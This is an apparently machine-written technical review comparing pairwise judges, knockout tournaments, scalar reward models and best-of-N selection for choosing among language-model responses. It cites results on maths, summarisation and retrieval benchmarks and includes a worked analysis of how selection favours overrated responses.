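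These separate scorers differ somewhat from the scalar reward models developers now build. SimCLS scores a response by how similar its encoding is to the prompt's, while SummaReranker encodes the prompt and response together and is trained to distinguish the best candidate from the rest. PairRanker's training labels came from an automatic measure of how closely each response resembled a reference answer, so they weren't human preferences either.

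Jiang and colleagues also compared selection rules on news summaries, using ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with a reference summary. When they compared every pair, the selected summaries scored 22.91 if they added up the raw outputs and 22.79 if they counted wins. One pass scored 22.77, SummaReranker 22.55, and the original summaries 20.90, so one pass achieved most of the improvement with far fewer comparisons. When the task was writing sentences from given concepts, one pass did slightly better than comparing every pair on one of the two measures.

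### Knockouts on maths problems

In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise model to choose among solutions to maths problems. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 432,000 judgements written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model reads two solutions, writes out its reasoning, and labels each correct or incorrect.

They used these labels in a modified knockout. Solutions with the same final answer form a team, and each match is between solutions from different teams. A solution advances if the model marks it correct and its opponent incorrect. If the model marks both correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both incorrect, both drop out.

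The table shows the percentage of problems on which the chosen solution was correct. Each figure is averaged over the three language models that wrote the solutions and over choices among 16, 32 and 64 solutions. Majority voting takes the most common answer, without using a reward model.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, scalar | 64.2 | 28.7 |
| SkyworkRM, scalar | 65.1 | 29.4 |
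| EurusRM, scalar | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| Pair-Preference, pairwise without reasoning | 62.4 | 27.8 |
| Majority voting | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM, knockout | 73.0 | 33.9 |

PairJudge RM's accuracy was about seven percentage points higher than the best scalar model's on MATH-500 and about four points higher on Olympiad Bench. But majority voting also beat every scalar model, and the knockout tournament may benefit from some of the same information, because a common answer starts with many copies and can survive even if the model wrongly eliminates several of them. PairJudge RM beat majority voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on Olympiad Bench.

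Pair-Preference, a pairwise model, did worse than all three scalar models on both benchmarks. This is surprising because Dong and colleagues trained the same kind of model and found it much more accurate than their scalar model on reasoning pairs. The selection rule may have hurt its results, since the description of the baselines mentions only taking the highest score and doesn't explain how a pairwise model would produce one.

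To isolate the effect of reading two solutions at once, Liu, Yao and colleagues trained a critic that writes out its reasoning about one solution at a time. They also trained a new version of the pairwise model with the same base model, problems and computing budget. The new pairwise model labelled solutions more accurately than the critic (70.4% vs 67.7% on MATH-500 and 64.2% vs 56.9% on Olympiad problems). It also made better best-of-N choices on MATH-500, even when solutions the critic labelled wrong were removed before a majority vote among the rest.

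This is better evidence for comparing responses than the results against the scalar models, though the labelling test gives the pairwise model an advantage. The two solutions in each test pair always have different final answers, so at most one can be correct. The critic can't use that fact because it never sees the second answer.

### Prompted judges that compare

Guan and Du's experiments separate the effect of comparing responses from the effect of the questions the judge answers. In their method, five prompted judges compare two solutions, each on one aspect such as logical soundness, and their vote decides the match. The alternatives include a generic judge that only says which solution is better, with one or five verdicts per match, and the same five aspect judges approving or rejecting each solution separately. Here are the percentages of correct choices among eight solutions by GPT-5.2,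 with GPT-5-mini as the judge. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, and HLE is a set of very hard academic questions:

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 |
| Generic comparison, one verdict | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 |
| Generic comparison, five verdicts | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| Five aspects, each solution separately | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 |
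| Five aspects, in pairs | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

Generic comparison was no better overall than the small scalar model. Across five tasks and two solution writers, the single-verdict version beat the scalar model in one of ten cases, and the five-verdict version did so in three. Extra verdicts raised accuracy by at most 3.2 points, which suggests that the judge tended to make the same mistakes each time.

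Dividing the judgement into aspects helped much more. Judging each solution on its own, aspect by aspect, beat five generic comparisons in nine of the ten cases. Comparing the solutions on those aspects improved the results further. Some of that gain may come from avoiding ties, because five approve-or-reject verdicts can produce only six different totals, and Guan and Du broke ties at random.

The differences also amount to only a few problems. HMMT had 93 problems, so the gap between the last two rows there is three problems. Choosing among eight solutions takes 70 judge calls (seven matches, each judged in two orders on five aspects), compared with eight runs of the scalar model.

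Ties also affect a result in *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which tested a judge on 500 pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. The judge picked the correct program 86.2% of the time when it compared the two. When it assessed each program separately, it got both verdicts right on only 59.2% of the pairs, but most of the remaining pairs were ties in which it accepted both programs. Breaking all ties with a coin toss would raise the separate method's accuracy to about 79%, reducing the advantage of comparing from 27 points to about 7.

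Other results favour separate scoring. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares a strong grader, which scores each proof separately, with two pairwise methods, a knockout and a tournament of all pairs. The grader chose better proofs at every number of candidates tested. The paper concludes that a strong scoring function with rich context matters more than repeated pairwise queries.

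A developer can also fine-tune a model to read all the candidates at once. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) compares this with scoring each candidate separately and finds that the better method depends on the task. On one general set of selection problems, the best separate scorer was right 62.6% of the time and the best joint method 41.6%. The joint methods were slightly better at choosing which software tool to call, by 93.4% to 91.1% on one test. The paper attributes part of the gap on the general problems to the joint method's answer labels, which can be sensitive to the candidates' positions.

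### Why accuracy on pairs isn't enough

In Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark, one of four responses suits each prompt. The best scalar model preferred that response in 69.97% of pairs but ranked it first among all four for only 49.16% of prompts. Choosing at random would give 50% and 25%.

The right response has to beat all three alternatives to come first. If the model gets 30% of those comparisons wrong, its best-of-four accuracy could be anywhere from 10%, if no prompt has more than one mistake, to 70%, if every prompt with a mistake has three. It would be 34% if the mistakes were independent. The actual figure is higher than that, probably because all three comparisons use the same score for the right response, so the model often gets them right or wrong together.

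Two methods can have the same accuracy on pairs and still choose different responses from a larger set. Zhou and Li used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 both to rank the four responses together and to score each one separately, using its token probabilities. Both methods were right on 60.75% of chat pairs, but ranking found the best response for 40.5% of chat prompts, while scoring found it for 36.9%.

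#### Choosing the responses a model overrates

Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses favours those that the model overrates. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of eight scores averages about 2.0, but the true quality of that response averages only about 1.0. This is still much better than a random response, whose true quality averages 0.

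Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of responses contain an invented citation and are worse than all the others, but a scalar model gives them the highest scores. The model ranks all other responses correctly. It will be wrong on only 2% of random pairs, yet it will choose one of the responses with an invented citation 7.7% of the time when N is 8, and 47% of the time when N is 64. A pairwise model with the same weakness would do no better under any of the selection rules, because those responses would win all their matches against ordinary ones.

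The results of Liu, Yao and colleagues are partly consistent with this. When Llama 3.1 8B generated the solutions, going from 16 to 64 candidates lowered the three scalar models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.4 to 1.8 points but raised PairJudge RM's from 61.0% to 65.6%. But when the other two language models generated the solutions, the scalar models' accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points and rose more often than it fell.

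#### What pairwise error can guarantee

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a link between a scalar model's error on pairs and the quality of its best-of-N choices. They measure quality by win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a new response from the same language model. The loss is how far this falls short of the win rate of some ideal way of responding. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

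$$N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the reward model wrongly orders two random responses from the language model. A tie in either the true or the predicted rewards, but not both, counts as half a mistake. The term $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much of the ideal behaviour N samples are likely to miss because the language model rarely produces the responses that behaviour relies on. More samples reduce $\mathcal{E}$ but increase the other term, so the best N balances the two.

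The factor N appears because choosing one of N samples can make any kind of response at most N times as common. If the reward model is wrong about 1% of responses, those responses can make up at most 8% of the ones selected when it chooses from eight, close to the 7.7% in the example with citations.

The theorem assumes independent samples and a true reward that ranks all responses, which rules out preference cycles. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be measured on the language model's own responses, so an error rate from a benchmark with other prompts or responses from other sources may not apply. At typical error rates, the guarantee is weak. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, $N\varepsilon$ is already 2 when N is 8, while a win rate can't exceed 1. The result is more useful for showing how the risk grows with N than for predicting how well a particular model will choose.

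Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can do much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. But they propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N grows, in which the response is chosen at random from a fixed top fraction by score. In the example with 64 responses, choosing randomly from the top eight would select an invented citation about 8% of the time instead of 47%. When the scores are right, though, this variant won't always pick the best response.

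### Using scores to make a shortlist

A practical compromise is to score every response with a scalar model, then use a pairwise model to choose among the top few. *H2CE* (2026) uses this design to rank places in a search engine. It scores all N candidates separately, compares each pair of the top K in both orders, and ranks those K by the results. With 64 candidates and a shortlist of eight, this takes 64 scores and 56 comparisons, while comparing all pairs in both orders would take 4,032 comparisons.

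*Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* (2026) reports that pairwise comparison was more accurate than separate scoring in image search. A fast retrieval model makes a shortlist of ten images, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reorders them. The right image came first for 75.7% of queries before reordering, 80.1% when Qwen scored the images separately and 84.9% when it compared them in pairs. Pairwise comparison took an average of 9.09 model calls per query, and separate scoring took 10.

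The final choice can't be better than the best response on the shortlist. In the image search, the right image was missing from the top ten for 2.7% of queries, so reordering those ten couldn't recover it. A longer shortlist reduces this risk but requires more comparisons. In *OpenDeepThink*, the best number of candidates grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the budget, so a developer with ten times the budget should have about four times as many candidates and spend about 2.5 times as much on each.

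A scalar model also tends to put the responses it overrates on the shortlist. In the example with invented citations, the top eight of 64 responses would include at least one overrated response 47% of the time. A pairwise model that detected the problem would reject that response, but one with the same weakness as the scalar model would choose it. Nobody seems to have measured how well a trained pairwise model corrects a scalar model's shortlist of language-model responses.
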